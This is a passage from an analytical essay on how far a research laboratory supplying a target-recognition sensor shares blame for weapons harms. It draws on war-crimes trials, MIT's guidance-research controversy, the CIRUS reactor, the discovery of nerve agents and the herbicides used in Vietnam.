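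The laboratory's staff would have to estimate how many firms could do the fitting and how many could match the sensor, and companies tend to keep that information private. Suppose the staff can say only that the probability of the munition is between 0.5 and 0.9 given the research and between 0.3 and 0.7 given willing engineers. The research's share could then be anything from 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.7), or about 0.42, to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, so the staff couldn't tell whether they or the engineers had contributed more.

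A cause's share in an outcome also depends on which background conditions are counted as causes, which adds to the uncertainty. Kaiserman notes that drink's share in causing a car crash shrinks if the design of the tyres and the camber of the road count too. A laboratory could reduce its share in producing the munition in the same way, by counting the steelworks, the bank and the shipping company.

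Chockler and Halpern deal with ignorance by separating blame from responsibility. An agent's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the laboratory's staff think it equally likely that they are the only supplier and that two others are also delivering full orders, their degree of blame for the munition is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 2/3.

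This lets the staff work from their own beliefs, but it also rewards them for not asking questions. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difficulty with a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 when judged by what the doctor believed. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the degree of blame is quite high when judged by what the doctor would then have believed. If a few telephone calls would have shown the laboratory's staff that nobody else was selling such a sensor, their degree of blame is 1 by this second standard.

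## What courts have required of suppliers

People also disagree about the state of mind that makes a contribution blameworthy, whatever its size. Lepora and Goodin think knowledge of the wrong can be enough for complicity, while Kutz requires an intention to take part. Criminal courts have had to choose between requiring knowledge and requiring purpose, often in cases where the supplier only wanted the money. Their judgments don't settle the moral question, because judges may acquit a guilty supplier when the evidence is thin, and prison takes more to justify than blame. But because the courts applied their tests to real suppliers, the judgments show fairly clearly what each test would mean for the sensor laboratory.

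### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that dealt in Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing vermin. The SS, one of the firm's customers, used the gas to murder people at Auschwitz. The firm took the orders, but the manufacturer sent the gas straight to the customer, according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947).

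The court convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and sentenced both to death. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior gassing technician. The best guide to its reasoning is the summing-up by the judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the officers trying the case. He told them that to convict, they must be sure that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused had known what it was for. The prosecution did not have to show that Tesch wanted anyone dead. Tesch's lawyer argued unsuccessfully that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime.

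A former bookkeeper testified that he had seen a report in which Tesch recommended the gas for killing Jews and undertook to train SS men in the method. Tesch denied it. There was no direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew, but the prosecutor argued that he must have known whatever Tesch knew, because he ran the firm while Tesch was travelling, for up to 200 days a year. Weinbacher's lawyer replied that killing people took much less gas than killing insects, so Weinbacher could not have learned of the killings from the size of the orders. Weinbacher was hanged on this thin evidence, which shows how much a knowledge test depends on what a court is willing to infer.

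Drosihn's case depended on his power to act as well as his knowledge. The judge advocate asked whether he could have influenced or prevented the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, he would not be guilty, whatever he knew about its use.

By these standards, a junior engineer at the sensor laboratory with no say over sales is in Drosihn's position. The directors control the sales, as Tesch and Weinbacher did, but they know only that the sensor will go into a munition, not that an army will use it for murder. If they learned that, refusing to fit the sensor would not help them, because they would still know what they were supplying and could stop the sales.

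Tesch's lawyer also argued for a lighter sentence, saying that the SS would have achieved its aims without him, but the court sentenced Tesch to death.

### Frans van Anraat

In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,100 tons of a chemical used for making mustard gas. Iraqi forces used the gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds, killing thousands of civilians. Van Anraat's case went through four courts, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) and the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

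| Court | Complicity in war crimes | Complicity in genocide |
|---|---|---|
| District Court of The Hague, 2005 | Guilty, 15 years | Acquitted |
| Court of Appeal of The Hague, 2007 | Guilty, 17 years | Acquitted |
| Dutch Supreme Court, 2009 | Conviction upheld, sentence cut by six months for delay | Acquittal left in place |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2010 | Complaint rejected | Not at issue |

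The chemical also had civilian uses, but the Court of Appeal found that Iraq could not have needed such quantities for them, according to Disarmament Insight's *War crimes* (2009). It concluded that van Anraat knew Iraq was making mustard gas and, since Iraq was at war, would use it "in the ordinary course of events". He remained Iraq's only supplier after the gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, which the Supreme Court took as further evidence of intent, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009). The Court of Appeal assumed that he had acted only for profit, not because he shared Saddam's aims, and counted the profit motive against him when it set the sentence.

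Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group as such. According to the International Crimes Database, the trial court acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved he knew that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population. The Court of Appeal noted that some international decisions require an accomplice to know that the killers intended genocide, while Dutch law requires only that the accomplice knowingly accept a reasonable chance that they did. The evidence did not meet even the lower standard, so the court did not decide which one applied. Van Anraat was therefore guilty of helping with the gas attacks he knew about but not of complicity in genocide, although some of those attacks were part of a plan to destroy a people.

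The sensor laboratory's staff have a similar gap in their knowledge, because they know about the munition but not about the unlawful attack. The gap matters more for them than it did for van Anraat, because using mustard gas in war was already illegal, and anyone who knew that Iraq would use it knew about a crime. An army can use a guided munition lawfully, so to know about a crime, the staff would also need to know something about this army.

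The judges rejected the argument that someone else would have supplied Iraq. Van Anraat "cannot counter with the argument that this would have happened even without his contribution", the presiding judge said in 2005, according to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* (2005). Under Dutch law, it is enough that the help made the crime easier, even if it was not indispensable. The Court of Appeal calculated that van Anraat had supplied at least 38% of the chemical that Iraq received between 1980 and 1988, and said his part would still have been important if Iraq had also bought some from Britain.

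But the same court also relied on the fact that nobody had replaced him. All other supplies had stopped by the end of 1984, so from 1985 Iraq's use of the gas depended on him "to a decisive extent if not totally". When sentencing him, the judges stressed that he had carried on when others pulled out under international pressure. They rejected the defence that someone else would have supplied Iraq, and treated the lack of a replacement as making his conduct worse. Because that defence was factually false, the case is weak evidence of how they would have treated a supplier with several rivals ready to deliver.

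### Weapons with lawful uses

Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutch timber trader in Liberia, is a closer match for the laboratory because he supplied ordinary weapons. He provided President Charles Taylor's forces with rifles and other arms, staff and transport, and let them use his company's premises. In 2017 a Dutch appeal court sentenced him to 19 years for aiding war crimes, and the Supreme Court confirmed this the next year. The appeal court found that he knew how violent Taylor's regime was. It also found that he had knowingly accepted the risk that its forces would use his weapons for war crimes, which is a lower standard than knowing that they would.

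In *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes*, Sluiter and Yau find the Kouwenhoven judgment troubling. The trial court in van Anraat's case had required proof that his chemicals were used in the attacks named in the charges. The court in Kouwenhoven's case never established what share of Taylor's arsenal he had supplied, or whether soldiers used his weapons for crimes or in lawful fighting. It found that he had contributed to acts of war, and seems to have treated this as a contribution to war crimes.

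By this reasoning, the laboratory's directors could be guilty if they sold the sensor knowing the army was brutal, even if nobody could show that the sensor had guided an unlawful strike. But Kouwenhoven did much more than sell parts. The court found that he had also encouraged soldiers to loot.

When several suppliers have armed the same forces, it may be impossible to prove whose weapons killed whom. For those cases, Sluiter and Yau would let courts convict a supplier who took a serious enough risk, after weighing four factors:

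- whether the help could have made a difference to the crimes;
- whether it could have served lawful purposes, and how likely that was;
- whether it went directly to the people who committed the crimes;
- how important it was compared with help from others.

The laboratory's sensor could certainly make a difference to an attack. In the laboratory's favour, the sensor has lawful uses and reaches the army only through the manufacturer. Its importance depends on whether rivals sell anything as good. Refusing to do the fitting changes little, since the sensor would go through the manufacturer either way. The refusal would help mainly on importance, because the laboratory would otherwise have supplied two important things instead of one.

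International tribunals have usually required that the accused's help had a substantial effect on the crime. In 1997, trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether the crime "most probably would not have occurred in the same way" if nobody had played the accused's role. By that test, a laboratory that supplied a sensor for an attack could have had a substantial effect even if ten rivals were ready to replace it, because the attack would probably have gone differently if nobody had supplied the sensor.

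### Specific direction

A knowledge test creates a difficulty for anyone who arms an army at war, because most armies commit some crimes and their suppliers usually know it. In February 2013, appeal judges at the Yugoslav tribunal tried to address this in the case of Momčilo Perišić, former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff. He had overseen the supply of weapons and personnel to the Bosnian Serb army, which besieged Sarajevo and carried out the massacre at Srebrenica. The trial judges had sentenced him to 27 years. The appeal judges acquitted him, ruling that help must be "specifically directed" at crimes and finding that he had aided the army's general war effort. They thought judges had to look closely at where the help was directed whenever the supplier was far from the crimes.

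That September, the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld a 50-year sentence on Charles Taylor, who had armed rebels in that country. They held that international law did not require specific direction. It was enough that Taylor knew about the crimes and that his help had a substantial effect on them. In January 2014, in the case of Nikola Šainović and other Serbian officials, a different panel of appeal judges at the Yugoslav tribunal also rejected the requirement. They said that Perišić's judges had departed from settled law, but his acquittal stood.

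Specific direction was formally part of the test for the act of helping, not the helper's purpose. In practice it worked partly as a purpose requirement, because prosecutors can rarely show that help which serves both lawful fighting and crimes was aimed at the crimes. Requiring it would protect the laboratory almost completely, because a sensor that picks out vehicles helps an army hit tanks as well as buses, and fitting it to the munition wouldn't direct it at the buses. Under the Taylor and Šainović rulings, the laboratory's directors would be at risk if they knew the army was attacking civilians and their sensor made those attacks substantially easier.

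The later rulings seem better reasoned. The judges in Perišić had a real problem to solve, but their solution excuses suppliers who know a great deal about an army's crimes if that army also does some legitimate fighting. Rejecting that solution would not make everyone who arms a flawed army guilty, because courts can still require that the supplier knew about the particular kind of crime and had a substantial effect on it.

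### Purpose in the Rome Statute

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is worded differently. It covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Under a strict reading, van Anraat might have escaped liability, since his purpose was to make money. Some lawyers read it more loosely, to cover anyone who means to give the help and knows what crime it will serve.

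In 2016, in a case about corrupted witnesses, the court's trial judges held that the help need not be substantial, because the article demands more than the usual state of mind. Sluiter and Yau read several of the court's other rulings, some of them earlier, as not requiring the help to have any effect. The Yugoslav tribunal's usual test therefore covers suppliers who knowingly give substantial help, while the Rome Statute covers those who mean to help with a crime, even if they help only a little.

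The laboratory's staff do not want civilians killed, so on the strict reading of Article 25(3)(c) they would be innocent under that provision even if they had fitted the sensor themselves. But Article 25(3)(d) covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and the contributor need only know that the group intends the crime. Staff who kept supplying sensors to an army whose commanders they knew were planning to attack civilians could be liable even if they did not share that aim.

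### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun companies, which Mexico accused of aiding dealers who sold to traffickers. The companies may have known that some dealers broke the law, but the justices thought that continuing ordinary sales did not make them participants in the dealers' crimes. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the companies had aided. Unlike the gun companies, the sensor laboratory has one known buyer and has heard that buyer's plans, but the plans are lawful as far as it can tell, so an American court would probably treat it much the same way.

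A year later the US Supreme Court blocked most American lawsuits over complicity in abuses abroad. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes, had accused the technology company Cisco of designing a surveillance system that officials used to find and torture them. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), six of nine justices held that courts may not create new kinds of lawsuit for breaches of international law. Eight agreed that a separate law on torture victims does not cover people who only aid torture. When it took the case, the court declined to consider whether liability for aiding abuses requires purpose or only knowledge. The ruling is about who may sue in American courts, and it doesn't clear Cisco of the allegations.

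French judges have been harder on companies. *War and business* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism and sentenced its former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison. Lafarge had paid armed groups in Syria, including Islamic State, to keep a plant running. The defendants said they knew nothing of the groups' terrorist activities, according to Justice Rapid Response's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria*. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026) reports that the company and eight co-defendants have appealed.

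Under French law, knowing that money is meant for terrorism is enough for the offence of financing terrorism, whatever the payer's aim. In 2021 France's highest criminal court took a similar view of complicity in crimes against humanity, a separate accusation against Lafarge. It held that knowingly paying millions of dollars to an organization with only criminal aims could be complicity, even if the payer just wanted to stay in business. The laboratory's customer supplies an army that also does lawful things, so the French reasoning would apply to the laboratory only if the laboratory knew much more about what the army planned.

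### When the supplier provides knowledge

Most of these suppliers provided goods or money, which can be traced. Investigators could work out how much of Iraq's supply came from van Anraat, and judges could infer what he knew from the tonnage. A method for recognizing targets can't be measured by quantity, since the manufacturer can use it in any number of munitions without ordering more. The manufacturer may also combine it with other people's ideas until nobody can tell whose method guided a particular strike. The supplier also loses the ability to cut off the supply, which mattered so much in Drosihn's case. Van Anraat could have cancelled his next shipment, but a laboratory that has handed over a method can only withhold improvements.

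Supplying information can still be a crime. The Dutch provision under which van Anraat was convicted also covers people who deliberately provide "information" for a crime. In his case, the quantity he supplied was evidence of what he knew. When someone supplies information, tailoring it to a particular use can be that evidence. According to the complaint against Cisco, its engineers built software to recognize Falun Gong members' online activity and kept upgrading it. If that is true, the design shows what they knew. Similarly, tuning the sensor to a munition shows that the laboratory's staff knew about the munition, while a general improvement shows very little about what they knew.

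These tests are harder to apply to publication, because an author has no particular recipient whose plans could be known. An American law on explosives and weapons of mass destruction therefore uses both standards. People who spread instructions to the public are guilty only if they intend someone to use them for a violent federal crime. People who give instructions to a particular person are also guilty if they know that person intends such a crime. This division seems sensible and roughly matches Wiener's reason for refusing the missile engineer's request. It would leave the laboratory free to publish but hold it responsible for what it knew about the manufacturer.

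The law goes much further for chemical weapons. Under Article I(1)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, member states promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. The treaty forbids developing, making and using chemical weapons, so help with the research can break the ban before any weapon exists. Members must also pass criminal laws that apply the prohibitions to people and companies on their territory. Refusing to fill the shells would not protect a chemist who had sent a weapons programme its production method. The convention still permits research for peaceful purposes and for protection against chemical weapons, and it largely leaves national law to determine what an individual must have known to be guilty.

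A ban on help this broad is workable because the weapon itself is illegal, so nobody has to ask which army will use it or how. No treaty bans guided munitions in general, but the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, forbids member governments from authorizing exports of conventional arms that they know would be used for war crimes. It covers parts if the exporter sends them in a form that lets the buyer assemble the weapon, but it doesn't cover know-how. Under the treaty, a government could therefore have to block a shipment of the laboratory's sensors but would not have to stop the laboratory from emailing the design.

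## How far the research fixes what the weapon can do

People who object only to assembling the weapon tend to think of research as a neutral input, like steel or electricity, that an integrator can turn into almost anything. Their critics think that good research has often determined what a weapon can do before anyone assembles it. If the critics are right, a laboratory that refuses only the assembly is refusing the part that matters least to the victims. How far research determines a weapon's capabilities varies from weapon to weapon, and a few well-documented cases show what it depends on.

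### Guidance research at MIT

The closest historical match to a partial refusal is the attempt by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to keep the Instrumentation Laboratory's research while barring its work on operational weapons. The engineer Charles Stark Draper founded the laboratory. In a press release, the MIT News Office (1966) listed the Polaris, Poseidon and Titan missiles among the laboratory's projects, alongside navigation for the Apollo moon flights.

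The laboratory specialized in inertial guidance, which lets a missile navigate without outside signals. Instruments on board measure the missile's acceleration and track its orientation, and a computer uses these measurements to calculate its speed and position. Small errors add up during flight, so better instruments make the missile more accurate.

Engineers describe accuracy by the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. If *c* is this radius and the misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that a warhead lands within a distance *r* of the target is

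chance = 1 − (1/2)^((*r*/*c*)²)

Suppose, with invented distances, that a warhead must land within half a mile of an underground missile silo to destroy it, but can devastate a city by landing anywhere within 5 miles of its centre.

| Radius within which half the warheads land | Chance of destroying the silo | Chance of devastating the city |
|---|---|---|
| 4 miles | 1% | 66% |
| 1 mile | 16% | nearly 100% |
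| A quarter of a mile | 94% | nearly 100% |

A bigger explosion is a poor substitute for accuracy, because the distance at which a blast destroys a target grows only as roughly the cube root of its power. For the least accurate missile to have a 94% chance of destroying the silo, its warhead would have to work from 8 miles away instead of half a mile. That is 16 times the distance, so the warhead would need to be about 16³, or 4,000, times as powerful.

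Guidance therefore determined which targets a missile could attack. The first Minuteman missiles had an error radius of 1.3 to 1.7 miles, according to figures from Donald MacKenzie's book *Inventing Accuracy* cited in Air Force Magazine (2016). They were accurate enough to threaten cities, but not for a strategy of attacking Soviet military targets. Many arms controllers preferred this, because a country that can destroy its enemy's missiles in their silos has a reason to strike first, and the enemy has a reason to fire before it loses them.

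However, the armed forces also had a say in how accurate a weapon would be. *Nuclear strategy and the development of military technology* (2010) describes how the US Navy specified Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, in 1957. Admiral William Raborn, who ran the programme, wanted a missile that could destroy "even a very hard target", and his staff considered using star sightings to improve its accuracy. An independent study for the Navy argued that the missile should deter war by threatening cities, above all Moscow, and that a 4-mile radius would be accurate enough. Raborn disliked the idea of burning cities, partly for religious reasons, but the head of the Navy overruled him. The final specification left out the star sightings and adopted the 4-mile radius.

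MacKenzie argues that missiles became more accurate because particular people and organizations wanted accuracy and won the arguments about it, not as a natural result of technical progress. The Polaris decision supports him. It also shows that whether guidance limits a missile depends on the intended target, since a Navy that wanted only to threaten Moscow had little use for a better gyroscope. But guidance research still isn't neutral, because a navy that later wanted to attack silos could do so only if somebody had worked out how to make missiles accurate enough.

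The Navy did come to want missiles that could attack silos. Poseidon, which replaced Polaris, carried several warheads that could each hit a different target, and the Instrumentation Laboratory designed their guidance system, according to Time's *Universities*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Origin of MIRV* says that multiple warheads and rising accuracy together greatly helped make attacks on silos possible. Spinardi's history of the Navy's missiles traces their development from the "city-busting" Polaris to the "silo-busting" Trident.

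### MIT's attempt to keep the research without the weapons

In April 1969, after protests against military research on campus, MIT set up a panel to review the Instrumentation Laboratory and the Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on radar and missile defence. William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school, led the panel. Its members included laboratory staff, students, and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who flew in from England every week. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) reconstructs the hearings from the transcripts.

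Roger Woodbury, the Instrumentation Laboratory's deputy director, stressed how much basic research lay behind its devices, though he conceded that nobody paid it for unrestricted research. He described building a guidance system far too big to be practical, to show that the principle worked, and then shrinking it. He estimated that private industry might have needed another two decades to make the same advances in inertial guidance. A programme manager explained that the laboratory's task on Poseidon was to build a prototype "to show it can be built", while companies such as General Electric and Raytheon did the industrial work.

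Other witnesses thought the laboratory was no longer so important. Experts told the panel that if MIT stopped its Poseidon work at once, General Electric and Raytheon would carry on with the multiple warheads at a higher cost. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser who had resigned his Pentagon posts over Vietnam, expected that closing the laboratory would merely give Poseidon somewhat "inferior guidance".

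Woodbury had an obvious interest in praising his laboratory, but his estimate is compatible with the others. Accurate inertial guidance may have been very hard to invent and much easier to continue working on once the laboratory had shown how. If so, the laboratory had done much to determine what Poseidon could do, and by 1969 it had little power left to change it.

Jerome Wiesner, MIT's provost, told the panel that the university should try to avoid "the development of things that kill people" but could work on fundamental technology that might prove useful in weapons. The panel took a similar position in its first report, in May 1969. It wanted MIT to keep both laboratories and move them towards civilian work, but to end the Poseidon work because it thought university laboratories should not produce prototypes and systems ready for deployment.

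Time reported that the members all thought Poseidon improper now that it was past basic research, but they split over research on aircraft that take off vertically. The majority defended it because the aircraft were far from production and might one day carry passengers between cities. Chomsky replied that governments would use the aircraft mainly to put down insurgencies.

The majority judged the work by how close it was to a finished weapon, while Chomsky judged it by what it would enable people to do. He would have allowed some research on defence and deterrence but banned contributions to offensive military action, counter-insurgency and any one-sided escalation of the arms race. Guidance research for multiple warheads was therefore objectionable from the start by his test, but only near the end by the majority's, when most of the accuracy had already been achieved. Chomsky's test seems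 better aimed at the harm, but it is harder to apply because much of the same research guided astronauts to the moon. It also requires a university to take positions on military strategy, which the majority thought inappropriate and Chomsky thought unavoidable.

Thomas Casey, one of many laboratory employees who wrote to the panel, thought that the designer of a missile's guidance system was no better qualified to control its use than a designer of television sets. He added that people who refuse to build a missile their government considers necessary are trying to dictate its policy. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't follow, because a designer who refuses leaves the government free to find another. Unlike the television designer, Casey's colleagues knew which missile they were working on and roughly what their guidance system would allow it to hit.

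In September 1969 MIT announced that it would take on no new commitments to design or develop systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", but it did not stop its existing Poseidon work. A committee began to review contracts using nine criteria, which the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin recorded in a 1971 account that Bridger draws on. The criteria included how much basic research a project involved and whether it lacked any "immediate identification with a weapons system". They would have allowed work on a better gyroscope suitable for any missile but stopped work on a particular missile, although the gyroscope might well improve missile accuracy more in the long run.

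MIT had some reason to think that a laboratory could change direction. In 1966 its Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had $300,000 in military contracts, all for research relevant to missile re-entry and space exploration. Its staff decided to look for other problems to work on. By 1969 its outside funding had doubled, only 35% of it came from defence, and its researchers were studying smokestacks, desalination and bladder infections. Ronald Probstein, who described the change, said that the same concepts applied to all these problems. His laboratory is good evidence that some upstream research is an all-purpose input. The Instrumentation Laboratory, by contrast, specialised in extreme precision, and few civilian customers outside the space programme would pay for that much of it.

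The experiment lasted less than a year. In March 1970 Ascher Shapiro, also of the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory, surprised his colleagues by supporting a complete separation. He argued that converting laboratories would only increase competition for scarce civilian money while the government's priorities stayed the same. That May, MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that the university would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, because neither the laboratory nor its contractors would accept the restriction. The laboratory, later called Draper Laboratory, became an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973, according to its own history (Draper Laboratory, 2019).

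The historian Stuart Leslie, whom Bridger quotes, concluded that "nothing had changed except on paper". MIT students still did research at Draper, and Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* found in 1980 that many scholars still had ties to it, while protesters picketed it every week. Draper went on to improve the accuracy of Trident II, whose guidance it began developing in 1981, partly by using star sightings, as Raborn's staff had proposed in 1957, according to the laboratory's *Navy Strategic Systems*. Seapower (2020) reports that Draper has built the guidance for every American submarine-launched ballistic missile. The Navy has since given it a $2.2 billion contract for research towards the next Trident guidance system, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics.

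MIT's partial refusal might have achieved little for the missiles' victims even if the laboratory had obeyed it instead of leaving. The staff would have gone on improving gyroscopes, and General Electric or Raytheon would have put the improvements into missiles. The restriction applied only to a later stage of the work, and the missiles' new powers came mostly from what the laboratory did before that stage.

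### The CIRUS reactor

A supplier can impose an end-use condition, a promise that limits what the recipient may do with what it gets, instead of refusing one stage of the work. Canada did this when it supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s. The reactor cost about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million as foreign aid (Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, 1996). The United States supplied the heavy water, and the reactor was called CIRUS, from the initials of Canada, India, reactor and United States. It started up in July 1960. Canada stipulated that India use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and the American contract for the heavy water had the same condition, according to Dawn.

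In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Neither Canada nor the United States had supplied a bomb. India built the plant that extracted the plutonium, and its own scientists designed the device. But they could not have tested this device without the reactor's plutonium.

CIRUS largely determined whether India could have a bomb by 1974 and how many it could make afterwards. According to Dawn, the reactor produced much of the plutonium in India's weapons. Unlike guidance research, it had no bearing on how accurately India could deliver a bomb.

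The suppliers had some idea of the danger. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, which opposes nuclear power, says it was well known that heavy water made reactors very efficient at producing plutonium. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if India used Canadian supplies for a nuclear explosive. The reactor had already been running for eleven years, and three years later India did almost exactly what he had warned against.

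The word "peaceful" was part of the trouble. India called its test a peaceful nuclear explosion, which sounded more plausible then than it does now because the American and Soviet governments were studying how to dig canals and extract gas with nuclear explosions. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says India cheated on its commitments and has since admitted it was testing a weapon design.

Clearer wording might not have been enough. When Canada agreed to supply the reactor, the International Atomic Energy Agency had no inspection system, so no outsider had the job of tracking the plutonium. Inspectors might have given an earlier warning, but they could not have taken the reactor away. Once India had the reactor and could run it, Canada could punish a breach only by withholding later help. Canada did so after the test, when India already had the plutonium and what it had learned from the explosion.

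Supplier states concluded that they needed more than a promise. From 1976 Canada required new customers without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities, not just of what Canada had sold them. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its 1978 guidelines, members were to ask recipients to rule out any nuclear explosion, which closed the "peaceful" loophole, and to be cautious about exporting plants for extracting plutonium or enriching uranium. The US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act the same year. *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* attributes the law to Congress's anger on learning that the government had concealed the part American heavy water played.

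The threat of lost cooperation was also weaker than it looked. Canada and India signed a new nuclear agreement in 2010, and its text refers to "the existence of past cooperation between the Parties" (Government of India, 2023). A country that expects its suppliers to return in a few decades may think a bomb is worth losing their help until then.

Canada could have limited India more effectively by supplying a reactor less suited to making plutonium. Such a reactor would still have helped with most civilian research, and India could not have changed its properties by reinterpreting a contract. AI companies try something similar when they build limits into their commercial models. These limits last as long as the recipient finds it hard to modify or replace what it has received.

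### From insecticides to nerve agents

In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for better insecticides when he made a substance far too poisonous for farmers to use. IG Farben reported it, as German rules required for inventions with possible military value. After watching a demonstration, the army declared the work secret and took up the substance, later known as tabun, as a weapon. It was the first nerve agent, a poison that disrupts the nerves' control of the body. Schrader's group soon found a deadlier one, sarin. Germany made thousands of tons of tabun during the Second World War but never used it in battle.

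Schrader's discovery of tabun determined the weapon's main power more completely than guidance research did for missiles. Accurate guidance is useless without a rocket and a warhead, and engineers have to make all three work together. Tabun was already as poisonous in Schrader's laboratory as it would ever be, and the army wanted it for its toxicity to people, which had ruled it out as an insecticide.

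The later work was still far from routine. Germany needed about two years to build a factory and start production, and accidents there killed workers. A company that reported the discovery but then refused to help manufacture it might have delayed the weapon considerably. IG Farben did not refuse, and one of its subsidiaries ran the factory.

Schrader is hard to blame for the first discovery, since he was trying to kill insects and nobody had yet heard of nerve agents. His position changed once the army explained its interest, because he then knew what his results were for. Reporting the first discovery falls somewhere in between, because it gave the army its weapon, but the law required it and he worked under a dictatorship.

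When something similar happened in Britain in the early 1950s, specialists already knew that insecticide research could turn up nerve agents. Ranajit Ghosh, a chemist at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), found a group of very potent insecticides. The company put one of them on sale in 1954 and later withdrew it as too dangerous. The findings had also gone to Porton Down, the government's centre for chemical defence, which had asked companies to send it any highly toxic compounds they found. Britain shared its results with the United States. American chemists developed a related agent, VX, and the United States began producing it in quantity in 1961, although Britain had given up its own offensive chemical weapons programme in 1956.

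ICI could say it was helping Britain defend itself against chemical attack, and Porton Down did need to know what an enemy might use. But information about a poison helps attackers and defenders alike, and ICI had no say over what an ally did with it. ICI's research also determined less about the final weapon than Schrader's did, because it showed the Americans a promising group of substances but left them to choose one and make it into a weapon.

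### Arthur Galston and the herbicides used in Vietnam

Writers sometimes describe the American botanist Arthur Galston as the man whose research produced Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces used most heavily in Vietnam. As a graduate student in Illinois in the early 1940s, he was trying to make soybeans flower sooner so they would ripen in a short summer. He found a chemical that did this, and noted in his thesis that too much of it made the leaves fall off. Lambeck writes in a newspaper profile that Galston returned from the Second World War to find that somebody had read his work.

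Military researchers may well have used the thesis, but their programme didn't begin with it. In December 1941 Ezra Kraus, the head of botany at the University of Chicago, suggested in a paper for a government committee that the armed forces could use plant-growth chemicals to destroy Japan's rice and strip the leaves from forests that hid its depots. Galston made his discovery the following year. Botanists had known since the mid-1930s that substances that make plants grow can stunt them in higher doses. Galston's chemical was not one of the two main ingredients of Agent Orange, and at least five laboratories in Britain and the United States worked independently on one of those ingredients. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans and Agent Orange* (1994), military researchers studied both ingredients and nearly 1,100 other substances during and after the war.

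If Galston had never written his thesis, American forces would very probably have had much the same herbicides. Agricultural research as a whole gave the weapon its basic power to kill plants, and Galston contributed a small part of that research. At the time, there was no weapon for him to refuse to build, and there is no sign that he foresaw one.

Even agricultural research as a whole didn't settle everything important about the weapon, including where it was sprayed and how contaminated it was. American forces sprayed about 73 million litres of herbicides on South Vietnam, mostly on forest but also on crops. A review ordered by the American ambassador in 1968 estimated that civilians had grown 90% of the crops destroyed the year before. That harm came from decisions about where to spray. Much of the health risk came from dioxin, a highly toxic impurity that formed during the manufacture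 of one of the ingredients. At least one manufacturer knew about it by 1964 and took steps to keep the level down.

This is the best case for treating research as a neutral input, but Galston didn't rely on it. In 1966 he organized a petition asking President Johnson to stop the spraying. In 1970 he proposed the word "ecocide" for the deliberate destruction of an environment and called for a ban on it. He had once thought that scientists could stay out of trouble by avoiding harmful projects, but he came to believe that almost any finding could be misused and that scientists should stay involved with their work to the end. As a botanist who understood what the herbicides did, he was well placed to object to them whether or not his thesis had led to Agent Orange.

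### Finding the performance that limits the weapon

The history suggests asking first whether the research improves whatever limits the weapon's performance. Suppose the sensor laboratory's munition hits its intended target only if the sensor picks out the right object and the steering brings the munition to it. If the two are independent, the chance of a hit is the chance of recognition multiplied by the chance of accurate steering.

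| Munition | Now | With a sensor that is right 90% of the time | With perfect steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition 60%, steering 95% | 57% | 86% | 60% |
| Recognition 60%, steering 30% | 18% | 27% | 60% |

In the first row, recognition limits the munition, and the laboratory's new sensor improves it far more than any improvement in steering could. In the second row, the same sensor adds only 9 percentage points, because most munitions miss regardless of what the sensor sees. The laboratory did the same research in both cases, but that research determines much more of what the first munition can do.

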